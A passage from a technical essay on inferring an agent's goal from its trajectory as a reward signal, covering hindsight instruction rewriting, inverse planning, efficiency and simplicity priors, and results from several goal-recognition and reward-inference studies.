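In the mug example, this reward would be log 0.40 = −0.92 before the shift and log 0.36 = −1.02 after it, so it doesn't jump. But it gives no credit for similar goals, because it is the logarithm of the expected reward under a similarity function that returns 1 for identical wording and 0 for anything else. If the judge would have phrased the goal differently, the instruction gets a low score even when the judge has understood the video.

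Longer instructions also tend to score lower, because each extra word adds a term that is zero or negative. This matters when comparing different instructions, but not when comparing attempts at the same one.

Lubana and colleagues tested the idea on seven types of task for a simulated robot arm. They connected a vision model to a language model through a small network trained on about 270,000 demonstrations. When the network learned only from successful videos, playing a simple pick-and-place video backwards lowered the instruction's average score only slightly, from −4.56 to −5.72. When they also trained it to give bad examples low scores, reversing the video lowered the average from −6.55 to −32.30. But those bad examples included reversed videos, so this partly tests what the network had been trained to do.

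Rotating an object remained difficult even then. The correct video scored −4.65 and the reversed one −4.61, perhaps because a rotation played backwards is still a rotation. Naming a different object in the instruction changed the score only from −4.66 to −4.67. If the video shows which object turned, that looks more like judge error than ambiguity. The paper didn't train a policy on these rewards. TOPReward, a more recent method for robot videos, also has a likelihood variant.

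### Listing every goal

A method can also keep all the goals that fit the trajectory. Hindsight experience replay, which stores failed attempts under goals they did reach, usually avoids the problem by assuming that each state achieves one goal. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) points out that it needs a function mapping each state to that goal. This assumption may hold when the goal is a final position on a map, but a kitchen with an open cupboard, a running tap and a spoon on the floor achieves several goals at once.

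*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECHO, a method that drops this assumption. After each attempt, a language model summarises what happened, lists goals the agent could have achieved, and writes a short plan for each. If the memory already contains a plan for one of these goals, ECHO keeps the shorter plan.

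In one example, an agent in a grid world failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way. The model wrote a plan for picking up the star, although the agent had never touched it. Hu and colleagues gave 40 such plans back to the agent, and it succeeded with 34. Of the six failures, four happened because the agent didn't follow the plan and two because the plan contained an impossible step.

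ECHO can list every goal in the grid world because the prompt says the goal is always to pick up an object, and each environment has only four objects. In a second environment, where the agent gathered information from simulated colleagues, Hu and colleagues found that asking for a single improved trajectory worked better. The trajectories there were long, and storing many at once took up too much of the agent's context.

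The lists are useful as a memory because the agent may need any of the plans later, but they would be less useful as a reward. If the robot earned the full reward whenever "put the mug in the sink" appeared on a list of achievable goals, it could earn it just by looking at the mug and the sink. Restricting the list to goals the trajectory fulfilled would solve this, but then checking the list for the instruction would be the same as direct verification.

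### Rewriting the instruction to fit the outcome

*AgentBrew* (September 2026) rewrites instructions for use as training data by prompting a model with the original task and asking it to remove whatever the agent didn't do, with as few edits as possible. This settles most of the ambiguity, because the model keeps the parts of the original request that the trajectory supports and doesn't have to choose among every goal that fits. The same prompt would work poorly for a blind goal-inference reward, because the judge would see the task it is supposed to infer.

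*AgentHER* (2026) also works with failed attempts, but it writes a new instruction and checks it. The observations must support every factual claim in the instruction, and two language models must each be sufficiently confident that the trajectory fulfils it. Several instructions could pass both checks for the same trajectory.

*AgentBrew* also gives more weight to actions that help to predict the rewritten instruction. If Lₜ is the negative log-probability of that instruction after step t, the credit for the step is

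wₜ = Lₜ₋₁ − Lₜ.

Suppose the rewritten instruction is "put the mug in the sink", and a model initially gives it a probability of 1/64. The probabilities below are invented, and the credits are in bits.

| Step | Probability of the instruction afterwards | Credit | Training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| take out the mug | 1/16 | 2 | 1.33 |
| knock down the spoon | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| put the mug in the sink | 1/2 | 3 | 2 |
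| turn on the tap | 2/5 | −0.32 | 0 |

The credits add up to 4.68 bits, which is all the information the trajectory provides about the instruction. *AgentBrew* sets negative credits to zero and scales the rest so that the largest weight in each trajectory is 2. The policy then learns from the two useful steps and ignores the spoon and the tap.

With this method, a 32-billion-parameter model completed 21.4% of test tasks on GitHub, up from 10.7%. Its completion rate rose from 3.6% to 14.2% on Notion, a note-taking application, and from 14.3% to 23.8% on PostgreSQL, a database system. To isolate the effect of rewriting, another model was trained on the original Notion instructions with the same weighting method, and it completed 7.1%. The Notion percentages are consistent with a test set of 28 tasks, in which case the difference between 14.2% and 7.1% is only two tasks. The average score for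 partial completion also improved, from 65.6 to 70.1.

The credits can help detect some bad rewrites. GPT-5 sorted the rewritten instructions by whether they matched their trajectories, and the mismatched ones had clearly lower credits. But low credits only help identify instructions that the trajectory doesn't support. If the rewritten instruction were "knock a spoon to the floor", the moment the spoon fell would get a high credit.

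## How much does it help to assume the agent acts efficiently?

A robot whose only goal was to get a spoon onto the floor would have no reason to open a cupboard and take out a mug first. People often reason this way about one another, assuming that an agent goes to no more trouble than its goal requires and discounting any goal that would make most of the behaviour a waste of effort. Applying this assumption requires only a rough estimate of how much effort each goal would take, not knowledge of which goals are common.

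### Planning in reverse

A planner starts from a goal and looks for a cheap sequence of actions that reaches it. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, turned this around. For each goal on a list, their method finds the lowest cost of reaching it, and then the lowest cost of reaching it by a plan that includes the observed actions in the order they occurred. It keeps the goal only if the two costs are the same:

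c(G, O) = c(G),

where G is the goal and O is the observed sequence of actions. In one example, an agent starts in room A of a building and may be heading for room C, I or K. An observer sees it move from A to B and later from F to G. Both moves can be part of a shortest route to I or to K, but not to C, so the method rejects C. It can't choose between I and K, because it filters goals without ranking them.

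Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, proposed a version with probabilities as an account of how people understand behaviour. They assume that an agent usually takes the cheaper actions but sometimes doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The last two factors are the likelihood and the prior. The likelihood is high when the actions are an efficient way to reach the goal. A parameter β sets how strongly the agent favours efficient actions. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect efficiency.

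Baker and colleagues compared this model with the judgements of 16 people, who watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals, A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. While the dot was on essentially the shortest path to both A and B, they rated the two about equally. Once it had passed a wall and stepped towards one of the two, they became confident that it was the goal. In another version, a gap in the wall offered a shortcut to B. If the dot went around the wall, participants thought B less likely, even though the dot had moved exactly as before. Their judgements therefore depended on routes the dot could have taken but didn't.

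### What the assumption rules out

A simplified version of the mug episode shows how the calculation works. Suppose the robot takes six actions to put the mug in the sink, each with a cost of 1, and the recording stops there. The extra cost of a goal is the number of actions the robot took beyond the fewest that goal needs. Give each goal the score

exp(−β × extra cost).

If all the goals have equal priors, dividing each score by the total gives the goal's probability.

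| Goal | Extra cost | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: put the mug in the sink | 0 | 0.495 | 0.37 |
| B: get the mug out of the cupboard | 4 | 0.009 | 0.25 |
| C: put the red mug in the sink | 0 | 0.495 | 0.37 |

Goal B needs only two actions, opening the cupboard and taking out the mug, so the other four would be wasted. At β = 1 its score is e⁻⁴, or about 0.018, which nearly rules it out. The goal of pushing the spoon off the counter would score about as low, since it takes only an action or two. At β = 0.1 the observer expects a lot of wasted effort, so four extra actions are only weak evidence against B.

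The discount is much smaller for waypoints near the end. If letting go of the mug were the only step left after "Hold the mug over the sink", that waypoint would have an extra cost of 1. At β = 1, it would still score 0.37, compared with 1 for the instruction.

This score is a simplification because it compares the trajectory only with the lowest-cost way of reaching each goal. A full likelihood would divide exp(−β × cost) for the trajectory by the sum of the same quantity over every trajectory that reaches the goal. Goals that the agent could reach in many low-cost ways would then score lower, because each way would be less likely.

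### Goals that share a cheapest path

Goals A and C have the same probability in the table, and changing β can't make one more probable than the other, because no other trajectory reaches either goal more efficiently.

A fuller calculation breaks some of these ties, but often in favour of a goal that is more specific than the instruction. A year after their first paper, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a cost difference:

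Δ = c(G, O) − c(G, not O)

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−βΔ).

Here c(G, not O) is the lowest cost of reaching the goal by a plan that does not include the observed sequence. In one example, an agent can move up, down, left or right, and its first move is up. All three possible goals are above it, but only one is directly above. At least one shortest path to each goal starts with a move up, but every shortest path to the goal directly above starts that way. That goal therefore gets the highest probability. Ramírez and Geffner consider this kind of result reasonable, because the goal predicts the observation better.

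Now suppose the kitchen also has a blue mug, just as close as the red one, and the person asked the robot to put any mug in the sink. A robot following this instruction would pick the red mug half the time, while a robot with the goal "put the red mug in the sink" would always pick it. If the two goals have equal priors and the robot picks the red mug, the red-mug goal gets a probability of 2/3 and the real instruction gets 1/3. With four equally close mugs, the full likelihood would give 4/5 and 1/5. The cost difference would still give 2/3 and 1/3, because it compares only the lowest-cost plan that includes the observations with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this approximation.

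The tap causes a similar problem. If the robot turns it on after putting down the mug, that action is wasted under the instruction but necessary under "put the mug in the sink and turn on the tap". Under the simple score with β = 1 and equal priors, the superset goal gets a probability of 0.73 and the instruction gets 0.27. In general, under the efficiency assumption, each surplus action counts as evidence that the agent wanted its result. A prior that favours simple goals could offset this.

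### The side-effects objection

Psychologists have proposed that infants use a similar principle, on which a goal explains an action if the action is the most justifiable way available to reach it. Butterfill objects in his lecture notes, *Mindreading & Joint Action*, that many actions are also efficient ways of producing side effects that nobody intended. In an example from *Goals and Targets*, Butterfill (2021) swings a little girl around to make her laugh and unintentionally breaks a vase.

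Pushing a vase off a table is an easier way to break it than swinging a child around, so the efficiency assumption does discount breaking the vase as a goal, just as it discounts the spoon. But some side effects can't be produced more easily another way. Someone who walks straight across a snowy garden to a shed leaves a line of footprints from the door to the shed. Walking there is also the easiest way to make that line, so we can't use the assumption to distinguish wanting to reach the shed from wanting to make the footprints.

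Butterfill also discusses an account on which an outcome is the goal if the mechanism that plans the agent's movements would plan the observed action when given the task of producing that outcome. This account helps with two other problems. Agents sometimes spend more energy to make success more reliable, and observers may misjudge what is efficient for someone else. An observer with a similar planning mechanism would make the same trade-offs and have a similar sense of what is easy. Butterfill lists only these two problems as solved in the lecture notes. The problem of side effects remains, since a mechanism given the task of producing the footprints would plan the same walk.

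The account also suggests that a robot's goal can be hard to judge from its movements. A language model that has never controlled a particular arm may not know which movements are easy for that arm, and may mistake a necessary detour for a deliberate one.

Another possible reply uses an older definition from the philosopher Larry Wright, which the notes also discuss. Under this definition, an animal does something for the sake of an outcome if the behaviour tends to produce that outcome and occurs because of that tendency. Leafcutter ants, for example, cut leaves to fertilise the fungus they grow, not to thatch the entrances to their nests. This definition excludes the vase and the footprints, but applying it requires knowing why the behaviour occurs. For a trained policy, the reason depends partly on which outcomes earned rewards in earlier attempts, and a video of the latest attempt doesn't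 show that.

Despite the objection, Butterfill accepts a version of the efficiency principle as a working assumption, because he knows of no published alternative that explains how observers could track goals without information about mental states. His version selects the outcomes that the action was "a best available way" of producing, and there can be more than one.

### When the agent is inefficient

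The efficiency assumption is weakest early in training, when a policy wastes many actions. In a grid example from Ramírez and Geffner, an agent takes a roundabout path to goal E. Their earlier method would reject all six possible goals, because no shortest path to any of them fits what the agent did. Their probabilistic method keeps all six, but it rates A, B and C most likely until the third step, and C and D most likely after the seventh. E is clearly the most likely only after the eleventh step.

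A detour can also have several explanations. Baker and colleagues describe a woman walking down the street who stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards her goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand such as posting a letter. Their basic model can explain the turn only as noise, so they built one extension that lets goals change and another that allows subgoals. Noise will often be the right explanation for a half-trained robot's detour, but a judge that assumes the robot acts efficiently will look for a purpose behind it.

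Suppose a half-trained robot takes 20 actions to do the six-action mug task, wandering past the stove and the window on the way. That is 14 more actions than the instruction requires, but the goal "Carry the mug past the stove and the window, then put it in the sink" might require all 20. At β = 1, the instruction's score would be less than a millionth of this strange goal's score. At β = 0.1 it would be about a quarter, and a modest prior against strange goals would be enough to rank the instruction first again.

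A judge therefore ought to use a low β early in training and a higher one as the policy improves. Allowing for clumsiness matters early on because a policy's first successes tend to be both rare and clumsy, and they are the attempts that most need reinforcing. But with a low β the trajectory provides little evidence, and at β = 0 the probabilities are the same as the priors. A language-model judge has no β to set, but its prompt could describe the agent as clumsy.

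Some inefficiency comes from an agent's mistaken beliefs about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (February 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids towards a goal square. All its moves were optimal in open grids, but only 66.6% were in maze-like ones. The researchers also trained a small network to reconstruct, from the model's internal activations, where the model believed it, the goal and the walls were. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal in the real grid were optimal in the reconstructed one. Some of this agreement is probably chance, since the agent had only four possible moves. Still, the result suggests that many of the wasteful moves made sense given the model's mistaken beliefs about the grid, which a judge can't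 see from the trajectory alone.

The same agent was drawn to keys it didn't need. One type of grid had a key but no door. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. In another type, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, which the agent picked up in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may associate keys with progress in games.

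An inverse planner would treat a detour to the key as evidence that the agent wanted the key, and this inference might be right. But the agent was instructed to reach the goal square, and it did so in 98.9% of the runs with a key and no door. In these runs, a goal-inference reward would be lower if the judge named the key as part of the goal. Where the two routes were equally short, collecting the key added no steps, so the trajectory alone shows no detour.

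### How well current systems infer goals

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, May 2026) tested language models on standard planning problems without worked examples. Each model received a formal description of the environment, an average of about 14 candidate goals, and some or all of an agent's actions. It had to return the most likely goal, or several if they were tied.

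The researchers compared the models with a method based on landmarks, which are actions that every plan for a goal must include. This method scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks that have occurred. The table shows how often the returned set contained the true goal.

| Share of actions shown | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Landmark method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% | 44.8% |
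| 50% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% | 69.0% |
| 100% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o, the oldest of these models, gained almost nothing from seeing more actions. A smaller model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often gave no usable answer and reached only 24.5% with all the actions. GPT-OSS-20B leads at 10%, but it returned an average of 4.9 goals there, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. If each correct answer counts for less when it comes with other goals, the landmark method leads by 39.4% to 27.6%. To base a reward on a single inferred goal, the judge would have to choose one from GPT-OSS-20B's longer list.

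Some of the models' mistakes involved confusing waypoints with goals. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes took an intermediate state for the final one, and GPT-5.4 once treated a finished sequence as unfinished. Gusmão and colleagues also found that models' explanations included relevant evidence that their scores didn't reflect. The models had to give their scores before explaining them, so they may do better if they can reason before scoring.

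The landmark method has an advantage for clumsy agents, because useless actions don't lower a goal's score. However, once the mug is in the sink, the method can't distinguish "put the mug in the sink" from its waypoint, "get the mug out of the cupboard", because the agent has reached all the landmarks of both goals.

These tests were easier than judging a robot video because the true goal was always on the list, and the actions came as text, so the models didn't have to recognise anything in images.

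In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (November 2026), Doering, Malladi and colleagues simulated pedestrians who walked to one of 24 destinations. Their neural network estimated a pedestrian's preferences, beliefs about which places were open, and destination, using only the pedestrian's current path and some of their earlier paths. They compared the network with an inverse planner that used the pedestrian's past visits as a prior.

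| Share of the path shown | Neural network | Inverse planner |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| 100% | 55.6% | 93.1% |

The 56% accuracy after the whole path is a poor measure of how ambiguous the paths were, because a complete path includes the destination. Doering and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to the network's design, which averages over all the points on the path and has no signal marking the last one. With half the path, by contrast, even the inverse planner was right only about a third of the time.

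The planner also had the advantage of a true assumption, because the simulator sent pedestrians along near-shortest paths. Doering and colleagues note that strongly irrational routes would break the connection between a path and its goal. Even so, the planner was only 67.7% accurate after seeing 90% of the path, and the final tenth added about 25 percentage points. Much of its success therefore depended on seeing where the pedestrian stopped, but a robot that has failed or run out of time may not have stopped at its goal.

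Knowing an agent's preferences can help distinguish its destination from places it merely passes. In a separate test, pedestrians came within 50 metres of a place they seldom chose while walking to one they liked. Overall, the network ranked the true destination above the nearby place more often than two simpler networks did, although the results varied with what the pedestrians believed was closed.

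### When the goal never happens

When an attempt fails, the trajectory can still be a very efficient way of reaching the failed outcome. If the mug slips and lands on the draining board, the trajectory contains no wasted actions as a way of putting it there. Getting the mug to the sink would take perhaps two more actions, picking it up again and moving it. An observer who counts the slip as a deliberate action will therefore favour the draining board as the goal. An observer who looks only at what happened before the slip will see that the robot was on an efficient path to the sink, so the inferred goal depends on recognising where the attempt went wrong.

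*TRACK-AND-COMPLETE* (Idrees and Choi, September 2026) used this approach to teach a simulated humanoid robot from videos of people failing at physical tasks. GPT-5 inferred from frames of each video what the person had been trying to do, and estimated a time window in which the attempt began to go wrong. It also wrote three candidate reward functions for completing the task. The robot learned to copy the person's movements up to a moment in that window and then to complete the task using the selected reward function.

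Policies trained on the task reward alone mostly stayed upright but never succeeded at any of the six tasks. With the copied movements, success rates were 100% for kicking a football into a goal and walking along a log, 99.3% for kicking a target, 75.8% for jumping onto a box, 56.3% for a handstand, and 41.7% for a backflip.

These results are only indirect evidence that GPT-5 inferred the right goals. Idrees and Choi chose videos with a useful beginning and an outcome that was possible in the simulator. They also selected among the candidate rewards by measuring success on criteria they had written by hand, which would help eliminate wrong guesses. They did not separately report how accurate the inferred intentions were.

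Naming the right goal also did not guarantee a good reward. For the backflip, the selected reward gave turning upside down a weight of only 0.05, although the hand-written criterion required a full inversion. When the robot stopped copying the person early, it jumped backwards and landed on its feet without flipping.

A judge might reward a failed attempt, such as the slipped mug, for its intention. The method avoids this because it turns the inferred goal into a task that the robot still has to complete.

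## Should the judge prefer the simplest or the most usual goal?

When two goals explain a trajectory equally well, as when a mug goes into the sink either to clear the table or for washing later, only the prior can separate them. Bayes' rule shows this most clearly when it compares the two goals as odds:

P(g₁ | τ) / P(g₂ | τ) = [P(τ | g₁) / P(τ | g₂)] × [P(g₁) / P(g₂)].

If both goals make the trajectory equally likely, the first factor on the right is 1, so watching the trajectory doesn't change the odds. A judge that gave nine-to-one odds for washing over clearing the table beforehand should give the same odds afterward.

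The prior could favour goals that people often have, or goals with short descriptions. These two criteria can rank goals differently. For example, "Break the mug" is shorter than "Load the dishwasher but leave out the good knives", but people ask for it much less often.

### Counting the bits

A goal's description length is the number of bits needed to state it in a chosen language. On its own, this measure would always favour vague goals, since "do something" is short and fits everything. A two-part code corrects for this by adding the bits needed to pick out the observed trajectory among all those that fulfil the goal:

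total length = L(g) + L(τ | g).

If M trajectories fulfil the goal and all are equally likely, the second part is log₂ M bits. The judge chooses the goal with the smallest total. This is Bayes' rule in another form, with prior 2^(−L(g)) and likelihood 2^(−L(τ | g)), so each extra bit halves a goal's probability.

In an invented example, "put a mug in the sink" takes 10 bits to state, and "put a mug in the sink upside down with its handle to the left" takes 18. About a million trajectories (2²⁰) fulfil the general goal, and 8,192 of them (2¹³) also fulfil the specific one.

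| Trajectories seen | General goal | Specific goal | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 18 + 13 = 31 | 2 to 1 for the general goal |
| 2 | 10 + 40 = 50 | 18 + 26 = 44 | 64 to 1 for the specific goal |
| 3 | 10 + 60 = 70 | 18 + 39 = 57 | 8,192 to 1 for the specific goal |

The specific goal takes 8 more bits to state than the general one, but it shortens the description of each matching trajectory by 7 bits. After one trajectory, the total description is still 1 bit longer with the specific goal, even if the person did ask for the mug to be upside down with its handle to the left. A second matching trajectory would make the total 6 bits shorter. If the robot had only the general goal, its second mug would end up that way just once in 128 attempts, so a second trajectory would usually rule the specific goal out.

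One trajectory can be enough to favor the longer goal if the extra action would be unlikely under the shorter one. Suppose "and turn on the tap" adds 5 bits to the instruction. If a robot that only wanted the mug in the sink would run the tap in one attempt out of eight, the longer goal saves 3 bits in describing the trajectory, which is too little to justify its extra length. If such a robot would run the tap only once in 100 attempts, the longer goal saves 6.6 bits and becomes the better explanation. This kind of prior therefore reduces the tendency of inverse planning to treat every extra action as part of the goal, but doesn't eliminate it.

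### Why narrower goals gain

The saving of 7 bits per trajectory is an instance of the size principle, which Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, used to explain how people learn words from a few examples. If someone draws n examples at random from a set h, the probability of those examples is

(1 / size of h)ⁿ.

Smaller sets get a higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

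In one experiment, 22 students saw objects with made-up names and picked out other objects that the name applied to. After one example, such as a Dalmatian called a "fep", they chose 76% of the available matches at the level of "dog". After three examples of the same narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, they chose only 16%. The second and third Dalmatians were still consistent with "fep" meaning any dog, but three Dalmatians in a row would be a suspicious coincidence if it did.

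The size principle needs a prior that favors some sets over others. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if a learner gave every possible set the same prior, the best hypothesis would always be the set containing only the examples. A judge who reasoned this way would decide that the robot's goal was to produce exactly this trajectory.

The principle also assumes that the examples are drawn from the set. For goals, this means that the agent has the goal and is equally likely to produce any trajectory that fulfils it. A half-trained policy may behave in much the same way whatever its instruction, so that the mug lands upside down only by chance. Every goal that fits should then get the same likelihood, and the general goal would stay favoured by 256 to 1 (10 bits against 18), however many trajectories the judge saw.

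People seem to be somewhat sensitive to this difference. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when the task made clear that the examples came from the category, though not consistently.

Repeated trajectories can also mislead. A robot with a fixed policy in an unchanged kitchen may make the same movements twice. If it takes 40 bits to spell those movements out, "make exactly these movements" has a total length of 40 bits after two trajectories, which is shorter than both 44 and 50. But the second trajectory was not independent of the first, so it should have counted for almost nothing.

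### Simple in which language?

In the mug example, the general goal led by one bit after one trajectory. A language with a short word for "upside down with its handle to the left" would reverse the result. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note that switching languages changes description lengths by at most a constant, the length of a translation program, but that this constant can be arbitrarily large.

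The constant matters less with more data. After one trajectory, the choice of language can easily determine which goal the judge prefers. After 100, the specific goal would have saved 700 bits, and few reasonable languages would differ by that much.

One sensible choice is a language that gives short codes to common goals. The most efficient code gives a goal g with probability P(g) a length of −log₂ P(g) bits. A goal that accounts for one instruction in 1,024 would take 10 bits, and one that accounts for one in 262,144 would take 18. In this language, the simplest goal is also the most usual one. The two can differ only if the language was designed for something else, such as describing positions and contacts in a physics simulator.

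### A competent agent or a confused one?

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument concerns agents that make mistakes. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Every reward function is compatible with any policy π, because one possible planner outputs π whatever the reward function is.

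The natural response is to choose the simplest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this leads to absurd answers, including these three:

| Planner | Reward function | What the agent would be like |
|---|---|---|
| follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | wants nothing |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 otherwise | wants to do exactly what it does |
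| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 otherwise | dislikes everything it does |

All three pairs are close to the shortest possible description. Applying p to R in any compatible pair produces the policy, and a short program can turn the policy into any of the three pairs. If that program takes at most c bits, each of the three is at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair.

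A realistic account of a person would be longer because it would have to specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy alone doesn't determine which of these patterns are mistakes. This part of the argument is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative evidence.

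They do prove that simplicity can't separate a reward function from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

and the new pair takes only a few more bits to describe. A robot that wants the mug in the sink and acts sensibly is about as simple as one that wants to keep the mug out of the sink and gets everything backwards. Counting computing time as well as length doesn't help, and neither does requiring only the planner or only the reward function to be simple.

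In one poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. Seeing how Alice reached her decision could show which one she has.

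Even if both accounts predict the same behaviour, the difference between them matters for a goal-inference reward, because the reward depends on which one the judge picks. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, accepts that such a difference doesn't matter for scientific theories, because no data can change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions, and either will do for making predictions.

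Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about one another's motives, so they must share some of these assumptions. One such assumption in inverse planning is that β is positive, which excludes agents that systematically prefer wasteful actions. A language model has probably learned many others from human writing, so it would be very unlikely to suggest that a robot carried a mug to the sink because the robot wanted to avoid doing so.

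The argument assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. A judge with one trajectory knows much less, and the slipped mug shows the problem on a small scale. The explanation that the robot aimed for the draining board may well be shorter, because it doesn't need to mention a slip. A judge that valued only simplicity would therefore tend to describe failures as successes at some other goal.

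If the judge only has to say what the robot accomplished, it can ignore the robot's planner, because whether the mug is in the sink doesn't depend on how competent the robot is. But every goal that the trajectory fulfils is still a candidate.

### Where a judge's prior comes from

When a language model names a goal, it relies on a prior, learned in training, about which tasks are usual. Nobody writes this prior down, and its frequencies may be wrong for the setting. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, found evidence of such a mismatch in a study of 100 people, who watched an agent stack lettered blocks and guessed what word it was spelling. Depending on the blocks, there were between 145 and 807 possible words.

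The researchers modelled these guesses with inverse planning and a prior based on how often each word occurs in ordinary text. The raw frequencies fitted the guesses poorly. A much flatter prior fitted best, with a "temperature" of 4, which in the usual formula means taking the fourth root of each frequency, so that a word 10,000 times as common as another becomes only 10 times as likely. People apparently expect rarer words in a word game than in everyday text. Instructions written to train a robot may also be stranger than the household tasks people usually write about. If so, a judge that doesn't allow for this will favour ordinary tasks too strongly.

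The prior also affects which goals a judge considers at all, and a judge can't choose a goal it never considers. The model that best matched people kept only two samples at a time. It completed the letters already stacked, then discarded words that made the latest move irrational. With "i" on top of "nk", it might propose "pink", then discard it if the agent put a "t" on the "p". People behaved similarly, and when the first moves were misleading, they tended to stick with wrong guesses such as "atom" and "custom".

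Writing goals as programs makes the language explicit. Davidson, Todd and colleagues, in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, collected 394 goals that people invented for a game in which they launch a ball at bins, portals and conveyor belts. One goal was to land the ball in a basket, with bonus points for breaking boxes. The researchers translated each goal into a short program that scores any shot, and measured the program's complexity by its number of conditions and the size of its syntax tree.

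In this collection, more complex programs tended to award points for a slightly larger share of possible shots (correlations of 0.22 and 0.18 for the two measures). People often used extra conditions to add bonuses. The longer goal in the earlier mug example was narrower, but an "or" or a bonus can make a goal both longer and easier to score on, so a judge has to measure length and breadth separately.

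Davidson and colleagues also tried to identify which goal a player was pursuing from at least six shots. They set no prior, so all the candidates started out equally likely, and accuracy was well above chance with two to eight candidates. But each shot carried little information. On goals held out from fitting, the method's average negative log-likelihood was 9.61 per shot, compared with 10.49 for choosing at random among the 36,000 possible shots. Assuming natural logarithms, the gain is about 1.3 bits per shot. With only one shot, even a modest prior could outweigh the evidence.

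In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the reward program. The model is given expert and random trajectories, but no description of the task. It writes several reward functions in Python, and an evolutionary search keeps and revises those that give high values to expert states and low values to the others. A program's score doesn't include its length or how usual its goal is, so any preference for simple or usual goals comes from the code the model tends to write.

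On BabyAI, a set of tasks in small grid worlds, accuracy at separating expert states from random ones was better than trivial with one demonstration and perfect with eight. Sapora and colleagues suggest that so few demonstrations were needed because the language model has strong priors. But they also removed much of the ambiguity by using only the last state of each expert trajectory as a positive example. A BabyAI episode ends when the agent succeeds, so the model didn't have to separate the goal from its waypoints.

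Perfect accuracy didn't always produce a good reward. One of the tasks invented to test the method on something unfamiliar was opening a matching door. Agents trained on the inferred reward succeeded at it 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. On several standard tasks, both reached 100%. The model may have inferred a slightly wrong goal for the door task, or the right goal in a form that was hard to learn from.

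A fourth option is to learn the prior from tasks whose rewards are known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a network on behaviour from many such tasks. Given new behaviour, the network predicts the reward of any state. With enough data and a suitable network, its prediction approaches the state's average reward over all the tasks that could have led to that behaviour, weighted by their probability. Tasks that are common in the training data therefore count for more.

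The method can learn from behaviour that never achieves the goal. In one test, a simulated robot arm gestured towards where it should have put an object, without picking anything up. Policies trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true rewards. In simpler reaching tasks, some arms consistently reached for the wrong place, in one case for a mirror image of the goal. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's agent that gets everything backwards. Labelled examples let the network learn to reverse the error.

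Schwarzer and colleagues accept the impossibility result and replace assumptions about the planner with data. The main robot experiments used 1,280 tasks with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states each, although simpler tasks needed far less. The guarantee also requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples. That seriously limits its use for judging a policy that is still learning, because the policy's mistakes change as it improves. When the labelled states didn't cover every state the policy might reach, the method sometimes inferred rewards that the policy could exploit.

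### Ordinary goals and unusual instructions

Suppose a robot holds a mug under the tap, turns the water on and turns it off again. In 95 of 100 such cases the instruction was "rinse the mug", and in the other five it was "check that the tap works". If the robot would behave the same way under both instructions, the judge can only use its prior to choose between them.

| How the judge chooses | Right when the task was rinsing | Right when the task was checking the tap | Right overall |
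|---|---|---|---|
| most probable goal | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| at random, using the true frequencies | 95% | 5% | 91% |
| at random, using frequencies flattened at temperature 4 | 68% | 32% | 66% |

The first judge never recognises a tap check, so it gives a low reward to every robot that correctly carries out the unusual instruction. People made the same kind of mistake about the truck with 12-inch wheels. Flattening the prior helps with the unusual instruction, but it also makes the judge credit about a third of the ordinary rinses as tap checks.

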